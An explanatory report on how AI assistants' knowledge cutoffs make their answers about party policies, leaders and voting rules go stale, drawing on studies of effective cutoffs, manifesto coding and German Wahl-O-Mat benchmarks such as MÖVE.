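# Out-of-date AI answers about political parties and elections

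## How an assistant's knowledge of parties goes out of date

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions about political parties, candidates and elections. Much of the information in their answers comes from text that their developers collected up to a fixed date. After that date, parties drop policies, replace leaders, and make and break alliances, and some disappear. An assistant without information about these changes can give a voter an answer that was right a year or two earlier but is now wrong.

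*Neither facts nor function* (2024), by the fact-checkers at Logically Facts, put ten questions about the British general election of 4 July 2024 to three chatbots. The government had called the election on 22 May, and the test took place in mid-June. The ChatGPT version tested had no internet connection, and its data ended in January 2022. It correctly gave the number of constituencies, the rules on who may vote, and the ways of voting (in person, by post or by proxy). It could not give the election date or the candidates' names, and it referred the testers to the Electoral Commission. Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini had internet access, but their makers had restricted their answers to election questions, and Gemini would not even name the prime minister.

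Those versions are now old, and assistants in 2026 can usually search the web. The problem remains because search is added to a model whose own knowledge still ends at a certain date.

### Training, memory and search

A large language model, the software behind an assistant, gets its knowledge in training. During pre-training, the developer gives it an enormous quantity of text and adjusts its parameters, which are billions of numbers, until it predicts the next word well. Post-training then uses further examples and feedback to turn the model into an assistant that follows instructions. Anthropic (2026), the developer of Claude, describes both stages in its Transparency Hub and lists public web text, private datasets and text from other models among the training data.

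The knowledge cutoff is the date after which the training text contains little or nothing. Developers rarely make major updates to a model once it is on the market, as Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) note in *LLMLagBench*, so its knowledge mostly stays the same until a newer model replaces it. A model's memory, which researchers call parametric knowledge, is what it can state from training alone. Articles about the same party from 2016 and 2025 adjust the same parameters, and ordinary pre-training does not mark the later one as current.

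The model can also receive other text when a user asks a question. Retrieval means fetching documents or web pages and giving them to the model to answer from. The system prompt contains instructions that the developer places before the user's first message, and it often includes the current date.

If party X promised for eight years to abolish university fees and dropped the promise last month, an assistant without search will probably still say that the party wants to abolish them when a user asks about its policy. The assistant passes the question and the system prompt to the model, which generates a reply from what it learned in training, where eight years of articles, speeches and manifestos connect party X with abolishing fees.

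An assistant with search can go wrong at more steps. The model must first treat the question as one that needs a search, but the wording doesn't mention time, and Pęzik and colleagues warn that models with search can fail to recognise such questions as time-sensitive. If the model does search, it writes a query, a search engine returns some pages, and the software gives the model their text along with the question. The pages may include last month's announcement, but an old manifesto or an undated news article may rank higher. Mykola Makhortykh, a communication researcher at the University of Bern, told Logically Facts that search also increases the risk of picking up the latest false claims. Finally, the model has to answer from the new page rather than from an old page or from memory.

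Researchers have measured this final step using a change outside party politics. On 1 July 2025, Vietnam cut its provinces from 63 to 34, mostly by merging them. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tested language models on this reform by giving them passages from both before and after it. Seven small models with no knowledge of the reform gave the outdated answer in 14–30% of cases, even though they also had the correct text. Five models that already had knowledge of the reform did so in 0–5%. These five also differ from the small models in size or maker, so prior knowledge may not explain the whole difference.

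### Stated and effective cutoffs

Many models' knowledge stops being up to date before their published cutoff.

One reason is that training data covers the last months before the cutoff thinly. Writing about an event accumulates for years, first as news reports and later as analyses, encyclopedia entries and retrospectives. If a party changed its policy two months before the cutoff, the training data includes only two months of writing about the new position. To allow for this, Anthropic has published two dates for some of its models. It trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on public information up to July 2025, but describes the model's knowledge as most extensive and reliable only up to January 2025. The gap between the two dates varies. An earlier edition of Anthropic's *Models overview* lists one model with both dates in January 2026 and another whose reliable knowledge ends five months before its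 training data.

Old pages also outnumber new ones. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, showed this with perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, which is lower for more familiar text. They took 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles and collected a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They called the month whose versions a model predicted best its effective cutoff. RedPajama, an open model whose training data included a Wikipedia copy from 2023, best predicted versions from mid-2019.

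The training data explained the lag. More than 80% of the Wikipedia text in it came from versions older than 2023. Even recent web crawls contain many old copies of pages, and the filters that remove duplicates miss copies that differ by a citation number or some white space. The lag can be avoided, however. Models trained on the Pile, an older open dataset, closely matched the date of its Wikipedia copy because the dataset included that copy three times.

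In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) compiled some 20,000 questions whose correct answer had changed at least four times between 2000 and 2023. Llama 2, a Meta model with a cutoff of September 2022, scored highest when marked against the 2019 answers. The researchers then trained it a little more on the 2022 answers to questions it could already sometimes get right. Its score on other questions, marked against the 2022 answers, rose by up to 62% in relative terms, even though the questions didn't specify a year. The model had already learned some of the recent facts but had defaulted to older ones.

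Both studies used models that are now old. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) repeated the Wikipedia measurement on somewhat newer models and still found a lag. Llama 3.1-8B, for example, has a cutoff of December 2023 but fitted text from May 2019 best. The lag was much smaller when the researchers gave models openings such as "In 2021 there" and noted the year at which the next verb switched from the past tense to the present or future. Across 13 models, that year missed the true cutoff by about ten months on average, compared with 2.7 years for the Wikipedia method. So a model's verb tenses can imply a fairly late present even when the model fits older text best. Voters' questions are about facts, however, and the study's two factual probes gave no clear date.

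A more direct approach is to ask models about the news. Pęzik and colleagues selected 1,713 questions about unpredictable events from 2021 to 2025, about seven for each week. They scored the answers from 0 to 2 and looked for dates when the average fell sharply. The average for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B fell from 0.72 to 0.19 in September 2023, ten months before the cutoff they list for it. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and almost 0 afterwards. Its stated cutoff of January 2025 correctly marked the end of its coverage, but that coverage had been weaker for nearly two years. Grok-4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, stayed near 1.7 until late 2024, which matches xAI's stated cutoff.

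Asking the assistant for its cutoff does not help. When asked, Grok-4 gave November 2023 and GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021. Published dates can also be too early. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) notes that a model's knowledge may extend a few months past the stated date, and that a system prompt can add later facts.

A change may not show up in a model's answers even when the model has clearly learned it. Of the 67 models that Phan and Nguyen tested, at least 20 could usually name the new province when the question mentioned the reform. When asked only which province an old ward belonged to, 14 of those 20 gave the new province alone in at most 11% of answers. Adding "as of" and a recent month to the question brought the new answer back, for some models every time. Phan and Nguyen also found that putting today's date in the system prompt helped most models much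 less.

Newer models do better on this test, though not well. Claude Opus 5.5 gave the new province alone in 52% of its answers to the plain question, which named a district that no longer exists and so encouraged an answer in the old terms. When the question used the ward's current name, Opus 5.5 put the new province first at least 85% of the time, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still gave the old province for 82% of the names that had existed before the reform. A voter who asks about a party by its former name may also get an outdated answer, although this study didn't cover parties. The effect looks milder for office-holders, who are more similar to party leaders. Phan and Nguyen cite work by Hossain and colleagues (2026) on four models without assistant training. In 4–10% of cases, the older holder of a post outscored a newer one still present in the model's memory.

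### From cutoff to polling day

A model's knowledge is already some months old on the day of its release. Anthropic's current *Models overview* lists a knowledge cutoff of June 2026 for Claude Opus 5.5, and the company's Transparency Hub lists its release as September 2026. Both dates fall before the American midterm elections of November 2026.

| Date | Event | Age of the model's memory |
|---|---|---|
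| June 2026 | Knowledge cutoff of Claude Opus 5.5 | None |
| September 2026 | Release | About three months |
| 3 November 2026 | Midterm elections | Four to five months |

This gap is short by past standards, but much of a campaign happens within it. Several states choose their nominees in August or September, after the cutoff, so those results cannot be in the model's training data. The gap is longer for older models, which stay available alongside new ones. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives a cutoff of July 2025 for Claude Haiku 4.5, so its knowledge is about sixteen months old on polling day. The page also warns users that models may lack accurate information on later events. These gaps are measured from the stated cutoff, so a model's knowledge is even older if its effective cutoff is earlier.

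### Four kinds of change

The ChatGPT version in the Logically Facts test had data that ended almost two and a half years before the election. Every relevant kind of change happened in British politics during that time.

Parties change their policies. In September 2021 Labour promised to invest £28 billion a year in green projects, and in February 2024 it dropped the figure. A policy change is easy to miss because the party's name, leader and general direction stay the same, and the old promise remains online in hundreds of articles that were accurate when published. Parties also revise parts of policies, so an answer can be only partly out of date.

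Leaders and candidates changed too. Boris Johnson led the Conservatives in January 2022, but Liz Truss and then Rishi Sunak had replaced him by the election. A change of leader has a clear date and a single right answer, and heavy news coverage helps a later model learn it. Candidates for local seats get far less coverage.

A party can also change its alliances or cease to exist. The Scottish National Party and the Scottish Greens agreed in August 2021 to govern together, and the agreement ended in April 2024. When a party splits, merges or withdraws from the ballot, many statements about it become false at once. An assistant may still describe a party's programme accurately when voters can no longer choose that party.

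Voters also need to know the voting rules to act on what they learn about parties. In April 2022, three months after that ChatGPT version's data ended, Parliament passed a law requiring photo identification at polling stations in Great Britain. So even ChatGPT's answers about general voting procedure, the part of the test on which it did well, could go out of date. The problem is greater in the United States because registration deadlines, postal ballot procedures and polling places differ by state, county and even precinct, as States United's *AI and Elections* points out.

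How often each kind of change happens matters as much as how it happens. How often policies change varies by party and issue.

### Stale answers and other errors

Only some wrong answers about a party are stale, meaning that they were once true. To check whether an answer is stale, a tester can look for a date when it would have been correct. For example, "Labour will invest £28 billion a year in green projects" was a stale answer in June 2024.

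Poor recall is a different problem, in which the model fails to reproduce a fact that was in its training text and has not changed. For example, a model might credit Labour's 2019 promise of free broadband to the Liberal Democrats. A more recent cutoff would not fix this. Small models are especially prone to poor recall. In the test by Pęzik and colleagues, Google's Gemma 3-4B averaged 0.36 out of 2 on events before its drop-off date.

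Chatbots can invent claims that were never true, such as a Labour pledge to abolish income tax. Aleksandra Urman, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told Logically Facts that a chatbot generates a likely sequence of words and cannot tell true from false. The knowledge cutoff can lead to invented answers as well as outdated ones. GPT-OSS-120B declined only 32% of questions about events after its drop-off date and got very few of the rest right.

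Political bias is unequal treatment of the different sides, so an answer can be biased even if every fact in it is current. For example, an assistant is biased if it sets out Labour's case on health at length but gives the Conservatives' case one grudging sentence. Anthropic tests for this with 1,350 pairs of requests for the same thing from opposite political sides, and compares the depth and quality of the two replies. An assistant could get a perfect score on this test and still describe out-of-date policies.

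A test must be designed carefully to separate outdated answers from other errors. Phan and Nguyen recorded the old answer to each question that the reform had affected, and they also asked about places that the reform had not changed. The small models were right on 73–91% of questions about unchanged places. Where both the ward and its province had changed, they were right on at most 1%, and 88–95% of their answers were the pre-reform ones. This contrast points strongly to staleness, although the questions about unchanged places were easier because each one contained its own answer. A test of party knowledge can use the same method by recording each party's previous position and including questions about positions that have stayed the same.

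### From a change to a misled voter

When a fact has changed since a model learned it, the outdated version harms a voter only if the model answers from memory or an old page, the answer doesn't warn that it may be out of date, and the voter relies on it.

Some invented numbers show how the chain works. Suppose that voters put 10,000 questions about parties to an assistant, and that for 20% of them the right answer has changed since the cutoff. That leaves 2,000. Suppose that the assistant answers 40% of those from memory or an old page (800), that 70% of these answers carry no warning (560), and that the voter relies on 30% of the unmarked ones. The product is

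0.20 × 0.40 × 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.0168,

or 168 misled voters, if each voter asks one question. Each percentage applies only to the cases that survived the step before. Halving any one of them halves the result, so a developer who cannot stop parties from changing can still work on search or on warnings. Averages hide a lot here, however. In the week after a party replaces its leader, the first figure for questions about that leader is 100%.

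Models often give out-of-date answers without a warning. Developers train many models to decline questions about events after their cutoff, and in the test by Pęzik and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95% of the questions about events after December 2024. But a question about a party's policy does not mention a later event, and the model can answer it from older information. In the Vietnamese test, 14 models rarely gave the new province alone. Depending on the model, between 14% and 100% of their plain answers contained only the old province, with no sign that anything had changed. However, in 70% of its answers, Claude Fable 5.1 gave the old province and then added the change.

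The evidence on how much people rely on AI answers is indirect. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a poll from July and August 2026, found that only 20% of American adults thought it was easy to verify whether information from AI is accurate. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a survey of 2,140 adults in late September, found that 21% had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue before the midterms. The share was 12% for learning how to vote and 10% for deciding whom to vote for.

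## How often parties change their positions

The faster parties change their positions, the sooner an assistant's knowledge of them goes out of date. Political scientists have measured these changes for decades, often by comparing the manifestos that parties publish before elections. Most parties seem to stay in roughly the same place on the left-right scale from one election to the next, while a few move a long way. But a party's place on the scale summarises its whole programme, so it can reverse a single policy without moving along the scale.

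### Turning a manifesto into a number

The Manifesto Project, a German research group, runs the best-known collection of coded manifestos. The collection covers more than 1,000 parties in over 50 countries since 1945 (Lehmann, Franzmann and colleagues, 2024, *Manifesto Project Dataset*). The work began in 1979 (Volkens, 2002, *Manifesto Coding Instructions*). Many small parties are missing because a Western European party is included only if it has won a seat in a national election, and a party in a formerly communist country only if it has won two seats (FREE Policy Briefs, 2023).

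Coders split each manifesto into quasi-sentences, each of which makes one claim. "We will hire 5,000 police officers and give small firms a tax break" is one sentence but two quasi-sentences. A coder would put the first in the category "Law and Order: Positive" and the second in "Incentives". The dataset gives the percentage of each manifesto that falls into each of the 56 main categories.

The project's left-right score, RILE, uses 26 of these categories. Thirteen count as right-wing, including military strength, the free market, traditional morality, and law and order. Another thirteen count as left-wing, including peace, market regulation, nationalisation, and the expansion of welfare and education. If R and L are the numbers of quasi-sentences in the two groups and N is the total number in the manifesto, then

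RILE = 100 × (R − L) / N.

Suppose a party publishes a manifesto of 1,000 quasi-sentences, with 260 in the right-wing categories and 180 in the left-wing ones. Its score is 26 − 18 = +8. Its manifesto for the next election, also 1,000 quasi-sentences long, has 220 on the right and 300 on the left, for a score of 22 − 30 = −8. The party has moved 16 points to the left on a scale that runs from −100 to +100.

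The score is based on the assumption that parties write mainly about what they favour. Under this assumption, a party that wants more equality would write about regulation and public ownership and spend little space explaining why free markets fail.

The political scientist Chris Hanretty applied the scheme to the 2024 British general election in *How left- or right-wing are parties' 2024 manifestos?* (2024). He coded whole sentences using a language model that the Manifesto Project had trained to categorise manifestos, and he lists the ten most common categories for three parties. The following shares of each manifesto come from sorting those ten categories by how RILE treats them.

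| Party, 2024 | Right-wing categories | Left-wing categories | Right minus left | Categories outside RILE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 15.1% | 19.5% | −4.4 | 21.7% |
| Labour | 16.1% | 23.5% | −7.4 | 18.5% |
| Green | 4.2% | 23.4% | −19.2 | 39.5% |

These sums are partial because they leave out many sentences in rarer categories, but they show which categories most affect the score. Even the Conservatives come out slightly left of zero here because they, like Labour, wrote more about expanding welfare than about anything else. The Greens wrote most about the environment, which took up 15% of their manifesto but does not affect the left-right score.

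Some statements that count towards a party's RILE score give voters no information about its policies. Labour's third most common category, at 6.8%, was "Political Authority", which RILE treats as right-wing. It included Keir Starmer's statement "I have changed my party" and criticism of the Conservatives' record in office. These statements moved Labour's score to the right.

A manifesto's length also affects its left-right score. If the party in the invented example had added 1,000 quasi-sentences on the environment to its first manifesto, its score would have fallen from +8 to +4, even though it had said nothing new on left-right issues. To avoid this problem, Lowe, Benoit and colleagues (2011) proposed a scale based on the logarithm of the ratio of right to left in *Scaling Policy Preferences from Coded Political Texts*. After adding 0.5 to each count in case a category is empty, the party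 scores ln(260.5/180.5) = 0.37 with or without the extra text.

### Labour from 2019 to 2024

Hanretty compared his scores for 2024 with scores his colleagues had produced by hand for 2019. Five of the six parties he plotted had barely moved, but Labour had moved far to the right. Most observers would expect this, because Jeremy Corbyn led Labour at the 2019 election and Starmer led it in 2024.

How far the parties appear to have moved depends on whether people or a language model coded the manifestos. Hand coding had placed Labour's 2019 manifesto well to the left of those of the other left-wing parties, but when Hanretty ran the 2019 manifestos through the same language model, Labour's came out about as left-wing as theirs. The model also placed the Conservatives' 2019 manifesto further left than hand coding had. With the model coding both elections, Labour still moved a lot to the right,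 and the Conservatives moved a little to the right.

An assistant whose knowledge ended in 2020 would therefore have placed Labour too far left in 2024, but it could have placed the other five parties about right on this scale.

### How much parties move

Another way to measure change is to ask experts. The Chapel Hill Expert Survey asks political scientists to place the parties of a country they know well on numerical scales, such as from left to right or from opposing to supporting European integration. According to Party Facts, a database that links datasets on parties, the survey has covered Europe since 1999. Its rounds are several years apart, with regular ones in 2019 and 2024, so it cannot show in which month a party changed its position.

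Dalton and McAllister (2015), in *Random Walk or Planned Excursion?*, combined the Chapel Hill expert data with election surveys from many countries and found that parties' left-right positions were very stable. They found only modest evidence that parties moved deliberately to win votes.

McDonald, Mendes and Kim compared expert surveys with manifesto data and found that party positions were mostly static in the surveys, while the manifestos showed systematic movement for one-third of the parties. Experts may rely on a party's long-standing reputation and notice changes late, a weakness language models share. Alternatively, manifestos may vary for reasons unrelated to policy, such as a new author or a longer chapter on one subject.

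Random variation in parties' measured positions can look like a strategy. In 1994 the political scientist Ian Budge tested the idea that parties zig-zag, moving left after they have moved right and vice versa. The rule correctly predicted 291 of 431 shifts between elections, or 67.5%, well above the 50% that a coin toss would get. But Hanretty (2023), in *Do parties zig-zag?*, simulated parties that never move but whose positions researchers measure with some error. Over 1,000 runs of 431 elections each, the rule predicted the apparent shifts about as well as it had for Budge.

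If a party's position never changes and the errors in three successive measurements are independent, all six possible orders of the three scores are equally likely. In two of the six, the scores rise twice or fall twice. In the other four, the direction reverses, as the zig-zag rule predicts, so the rule is right 4/6 = 66.7% of the time. Scores that swing back and forth are therefore no evidence that the parties in Budge's data moved, though this doesn't prove that they stood still.

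How large must a change be before it is probably real? Benoit, Laver and Mikhaylov (2009), in *Treating words as data with error*, estimated the random error in every category and scale for more than 3,000 manifestos, and used the estimates to correct conclusions in earlier published work. The idea behind such estimates is that a party with the same policies could have written a slightly different text. If r and l are the shares of right-wing and left-wing quasi-sentences, and each quasi-sentence is an independent draw, the standard error of the score is

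100 × √[(r + l − (r − l)²) / N].

For the invented party, the standard error is 2.1 points at the first election, 2.3 at the second, and 3.1 for the difference between them. A move of 16 points is five times as large as that last figure and almost certainly real. If the two manifestos had only 100 quasi-sentences each, the standard error of the difference would be 9.7 points, and a move of 16 could easily be chance. Real manifestos deal with one subject for several paragraphs, so their sentences are not independent and the true error is probably larger. The formula also leaves out coders' mistakes.

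Worldcrunch (2025) used Manifesto Project data to compare German party programmes before the federal election of February 2025. Across four right-wing themes (law and order, opposition to cultural diversity, traditional morality and national pride), it found that most parties had moved to the right. Outside the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) and the new Sahra Wagenknecht Alliance, the shift came mainly from law and order. The political scientist Anna-Sophie Heinze, quoted in the article, preferred to call it a gradual development within a cycle of ups and downs. The Christian Democrats had been further right in the 1990s than they were in 2025.

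Another German series uses parties' own answers to policy questions. The answers come from the Wahl-O-Mat, a voting advice application that shows voters which parties share their views and that researchers have also used to test language models. It put 38 questions to the parties before each federal election from 2009 to 2025. *Analysis of the 2025 Bundestag elections. Part 4 of 4* (Tangian, 2025) uses the answers to order the parties for each election, with similar parties next to each other, and then fits the five orders onto a common scale. Among the large parties, the Social Democrats (SPD) moved between left and right by far the most. Tangian suggests that this may have put voters off, though data on positions cannot show why the party lost votes.

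In his data, the list of parties also changes quickly. Sixty parties took part in at least one of the five elections, but only 13 took part in all of them. The analysis included 24, 29, 31, 37 and 28 parties in the five elections, so the average party appears in about two and a half of them. Most of the parties that come and go are tiny, but a voter interested in one of them may most need to know whether it is standing at all.

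### What the scores miss

Suppose a party uses 20 quasi-sentences to promise to abolish university fees. At the next election it drops the promise and uses 20 to promise new nurseries and more teacher training. Coders would put both passages in "Education Expansion", and the party's left-right (RILE) score would stay the same. An assistant that still said the party opposed fees would be wrong, but the coded data would not show that the party's position had changed.

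Labour did something similar when it dropped its 2019 promise to abolish tuition fees in England from its 2024 manifesto. Yet in Hanretty's coding, "Education Expansion" was the sixth most common category in that manifesto, with 4.6% of the sentences. Germany's Free Democrats, a pro-market party, had rejected minimum wages but accepted them with restrictions in their 2013 programme. The programme's overall tone was as market-friendly as before.

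A party's left-right score can also move when its policies have not changed. In February 2025 the Manifesto Project (2025) reported that democracy played a smaller role in the German manifestos than in 2021. Democracy is one of the thirteen left-wing categories in RILE, the project's left-right score. A party that cuts its passages on democracy from 5% of its manifesto to 3%, and uses the space for technology, moves two points to the right on RILE, even if it supports democracy as strongly as before.

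Both cases occur because most categories measure how much a party emphasises a subject. According to Worldcrunch, for example, law and order took up 7% of the Christian Democrats' programme in 2025. A voter can learn from that figure that the subject matters to the party, but not whether the party wants longer sentences, more cameras or a larger police force.

Some of the project's categories record direction because they come in pairs, such as one for favourable statements about the European Union and one for unfavourable statements. Suppose a party's manifesto of 1,000 quasi-sentences has 50 favourable statements and 10 unfavourable ones, and its next manifesto, of the same length, has 10 and 50. The balance has moved from +4 to −4 percentage points. This shift does not affect RILE, the left-right score, because RILE includes neither category, so a researcher who looked only at RILE would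 miss the party's reversal on the EU.

Paired categories can show whether a party's tone towards the EU became warmer or cooler, but they do not identify its policy. Labour offered a second referendum on Brexit in 2019, and in 2024 it ruled out rejoining the EU's single market. A voter who asks about the single market needs the party's exact wording on it.

Questionnaires that parties answer before elections come closest to what voters ask. One of the Wahl-O-Mat's questions in 2025 was whether all motorways should have a general speed limit. If a party answers yes to such a question at one election and no at the next, a model that learned only the first answer now has the wrong one. Counting these reversals would give a direct estimate of how often positions go out of date.

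Changes in party positions are hard to count because the Wahl-O-Mat's questions change at each election. Tangian therefore compared the order of the parties rather than their answers to identical questions. A party can move in his order because it changed its positions, because the new questions happened to divide parties differently, or because the parties around it changed.

Repeated questions would also provide only a small sample. If 12 of the 38 questions appeared at both elections and a party reversed itself on two of them, the rate would be 17%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 2% to 48%. Pooling all the parties would narrow the interval, but the result would still apply only to questions that stayed topical enough to be asked twice. Parties may change their positions on those questions more or less often than on others.

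When several measures of a party agree, its general direction is fairly safe to state. Biskamp's *Die wirtschafts- und sozialpolitische Positionierung der AfD* traced the AfD's economic and social policy using five sources: its ten national programmes, Manifesto Project data, Wahl-O-Mat answers, the Chapel Hill survey and a survey of German voters. The results differed only slightly. Such agreement still leaves open whether a party has changed its view on a particular benefit or tax.

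Newspaper coverage can include changes of position that a party makes after publishing its manifesto. *Measuring party positions and issue salience with mass media and manifesto data* (Gessler and Hutter, 2026) introduced PolDem, a dataset of newspaper articles coded for the positions parties take and the issues they stress, and compared it with the Manifesto Project. Newspaper data can also miss changes, because journalists choose what to report and may not cover a small party's reversal.

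### Voters are slow to notice too

Voters who use an assistant may themselves have an outdated picture of the parties. In *Is Anybody Listening?* (2011), James Adams, Lawrence Ezrow and Zeynep Somer-Topcu compared election surveys from several European countries with changes in the parties' manifestos. They found no systematic sign that voters adjusted their view of where a party stood when its manifesto moved left or right. Voters' beliefs about where the parties stood did affect their choices, even when those beliefs did not match the manifestos.

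The measurement error described above could explain part of this result. If much of the apparent movement in manifestos is noise, even attentive voters would look unresponsive. In a related 2014 study of parties' positions on European integration, the same three researchers found that voters' views followed the changes experts had noticed, but not those in the manifestos. Few people read a manifesto, and most learn about parties from news, debates and what governments do.

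A new leader seems to help voters recognise an opposition party's position. In *The Informational Role of Party Leader Changes on Voter Perceptions of Party Positions*, Fernandez-Vazquez and Somer-Topcu (2019) studied Western European parties between 1979 and 2012. They found that voters' perceptions of an opposition party moved closer to its manifesto after it changed its leader, but not under an established leader. Their explanation is that a new leader makes a change of policy more believable. For parties in government, voters did not rely on the manifesto, whether the leader was new or established.

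An out-of-date answer is more dangerous when a party has changed its position quietly under the same leader. Voters who know that Labour has a new leader and a new direction may notice that an assistant is describing the old programme. But voters who missed a quieter change will probably find the outdated answer plausible, because it matches what they already believe. An assistant with current information could help these voters by telling them about the change.

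### A base rate for stale positions

The chain of invented numbers in the previous section started from an assumption that 20% of questions concerned something that had changed since the cutoff. A simple model shows what that would require. Suppose that a party reverses a share h of its positions each year, at a steady pace, and never changes back. After t years, the share of a model's remembered positions that is out of date is

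1 − (1 − h)^t.

The table shows this for three invented rates. Five months is roughly the age of Claude Opus 5.5's memory at the American midterms, and sixteen months is the age of Claude Haiku 4.5's. Four years is a common gap between elections.

| Share of positions reversed per year | Stale after 5 months | Stale after 16 months | Stale after 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.8% | 2.7% | 7.8% |
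| 5% | 2.1% | 6.6% | 18.5% |
| 15% | 6.5% | 19.5% | 47.8% |

To reach 20% within sixteen months, parties would have to reverse about 15% of their positions every year. That seems high for an established party as a whole, given the stability that Dalton and McAllister found. It is possible, though, because the left-right scale would miss most reversals of single policies. The relevant age also depends on the model's effective cutoff. If its knowledge of a party comes mainly from two years before its stated cutoff, that age is over three years instead of the sixteen months in the table.

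Parties change their positions at an uneven pace. A manifesto, a new leader or a coalition agreement can alter dozens of positions in a day, often shortly before people vote. Most British parties published their 2024 manifestos about three weeks before polling day. A model trained on text up to the end of May would have missed all of them, even though its training text ended only five weeks before the vote. In a quiet year between elections, a model with much older training text might still give correct answers about nearly all party positions.

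What voters ask about matters even more. Suppose that 10% of a party's positions concern subjects in the news, that it reverses 15% of these each year, and that it reverses 2% of the rest. Across all its positions, the rate is

0.10 × 15% + 0.90 × 2% = 3.3%.

If half of voters' questions are about the subjects in the news, the rate across questions is

0.50 × 15% + 0.50 × 2% = 8.5%,

which is more than twice as high. A test that gives every policy equal weight would then underestimate how often an assistant misleads people. The error could also go the other way, if voters mostly ask about the long-standing principles on which a party rarely changes.

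## German tests of party knowledge without search

Researchers have used German parties' answers to the Wahl-O-Mat to test how accurately language models state the parties' positions. Models without search get many positions wrong, but it is hard to tell how many of these errors come from outdated information.

### The Wahl-O-Mat as an answer key

Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education (bpb) publishes the Wahl-O-Mat for federal, state and European elections. Each party receives a list of short statements, such as one calling for higher taxes on air traffic, and marks each "agree", "neutral" or "disagree". The version for the 2026 state election in Saxony-Anhalt passed 500,000 uses within a week, a record for that state, according to bpb's *Wahl-O-Mat zur Landtagswahl in Sachsen-Anhalt erreicht halbe Million Nutzungen* (2026).

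The questionnaire makes a good answer key because the parties state their own positions, so researchers do not have to interpret a manifesto. A computer can also do the marking, because there are only three possible answers.

But the key can go out of date. Before the federal election of February 2025, the Christian Democrats defended the debt brake, Germany's constitutional limit on government borrowing, but in March they voted to loosen it. New parties are also missing from the key until they answer their first questionnaire. *GermanPartiesQA* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2024) covers 418 statements from eleven elections between 2021 and 2023, but omits the Sahra Wagenknecht Alliance (BSW), which was too new to have answered any of them.

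In that study, Batzner and colleagues asked six models for their own response to each statement, and the responses matched those of left-wing and green parties most closely. Asking for a model's own response measures its political bias, not its knowledge of the parties.

### The MÖVE benchmark

To test knowledge, researchers have to ask what a party answered. Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) at the state-owned company Bundesdruckerei did this in *MÖVE*, as part of a wider set of tests for German public authorities. Their answer key contains 4,788 positions of 64 parties from the federal elections of 2013, 2017, 2021 and 2025.

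Each prompt named a party, an election year and a statement, and asked how the party had responded. This was a closed-book test, so the models could not look anything up, unlike election tools such as wahl.chat and WAHLWEISE, which answer from party manifestos. The researchers put every question once to each of 39 models. These were the ten best:

| Model | Published | Share of positions correct |
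|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 67.1% |
| GPT-4o Mini | July 2024 | 67.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | August 2025 | 66.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 66.3% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | March 2025 | 64.5% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 62.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | August 2025 | 61.9% |
| Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | 61.0% |
| SauerkrautLM Mixtral 8x7B | December 2023 | 60.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 32B | January 2025 | 60.1% |

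A score of 67% is less impressive than it looks. As Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *From Global Benchmarks to Local Evaluations*, point out, the parties agreed with the statement in 47.5% of cases, so a program that always answered "agree" would score 47.5%. Suppose that a model knows a share k of the positions and answers "agree" to all the others. If the positions it doesn't know have the same mix of answers, its score is

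k + (1 − k) × 0.475.

For a score of 0.671, k is 0.37, so the model would have learned just over a third of the positions. The true share could be lower, because a model can often guess a position from the party's general direction. Someone who knows only that the Greens care about the climate would probably guess that they want to tax flights more. If such guesses were right 60% of the time, the model would need to have learned only 18% of the positions to get the same score.

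Some models did worse than the program that always agrees. The median score among small European models was 31%, slightly below what random choice among three answers would give, so ignorance alone would not explain it. Dalerci and colleagues report that some small models had trouble keeping to German or to the required format in other tasks, which may have lowered their scores here too.

The ranking is weak evidence about the assistants most people use in late 2026. The newest model in the test came out in December 2025. The researchers mainly chose models that an authority can run on its own computers, so they tested none from Anthropic and only small, openly available ones from Google.

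### Poor recall or stale knowledge

The models probably made most of their errors in MÖVE because they failed to recall or infer a position, not because their knowledge was out of date. Most of the positions come from 2013, 2017 and 2021, well before the models' cutoffs, so they were already on record when the developers collected the training text.

The 2025 positions are different. Six of the ten best models came out before that election, so they could not have learned the parties' answers. A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. In Tangian's series, which covers the same elections, 28 of 125 party entries come from 2025, or 22.4%. Suppose that these make up the same share of the MÖVE positions, and that DeepSeek R1 did no better on them than a program that always agrees. Its score on the three older elections would then be

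(0.671 − 0.224 × 0.475) / 0.776 = 0.73.

It would still have got 27% of the older positions wrong. Even if it had got every 2025 position wrong, it would have got 13–14% of the older ones wrong.

Scores can also differ for reasons unrelated to a model's cutoff date. The two GPT-4o models have the same published cutoff, October 2023, yet the smaller one scored almost five percentage points higher. A gap that large across 4,788 questions is unlikely to be due to chance. The larger model may, for example, have chosen "neutral" more often when it was unsure.

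Results by election year would help to separate the causes, but Dalerci and colleagues break their results down only by the models' developer, region and size. They also don't compare large parties with small ones, although many of the 64 parties get little press coverage. A model might do well on the Social Democrats but barely better than chance on a party with 0.1% of the vote.

*TiEBe* (2025) tests how well models recall world events and breaks down the results by year. Accuracy was fairly stable for events from 2015 to 2022 and then dropped for 2023–2025, in line with the models' cutoffs. Most models also declined more questions about those later years. A similar drop for the 2025 election in MÖVE would suggest that the cutoff was the cause, while equally low scores in all four years would suggest poor recall. This evidence would be weaker than in *TiEBe* because each Wahl-O-Mat has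 different statements, and some sets may be harder than others.

Even a drop in 2025 would not prove that the wrong answers were out of date, because a model that had never learned a party's view on a new subject would have to guess rather than repeat an old position.

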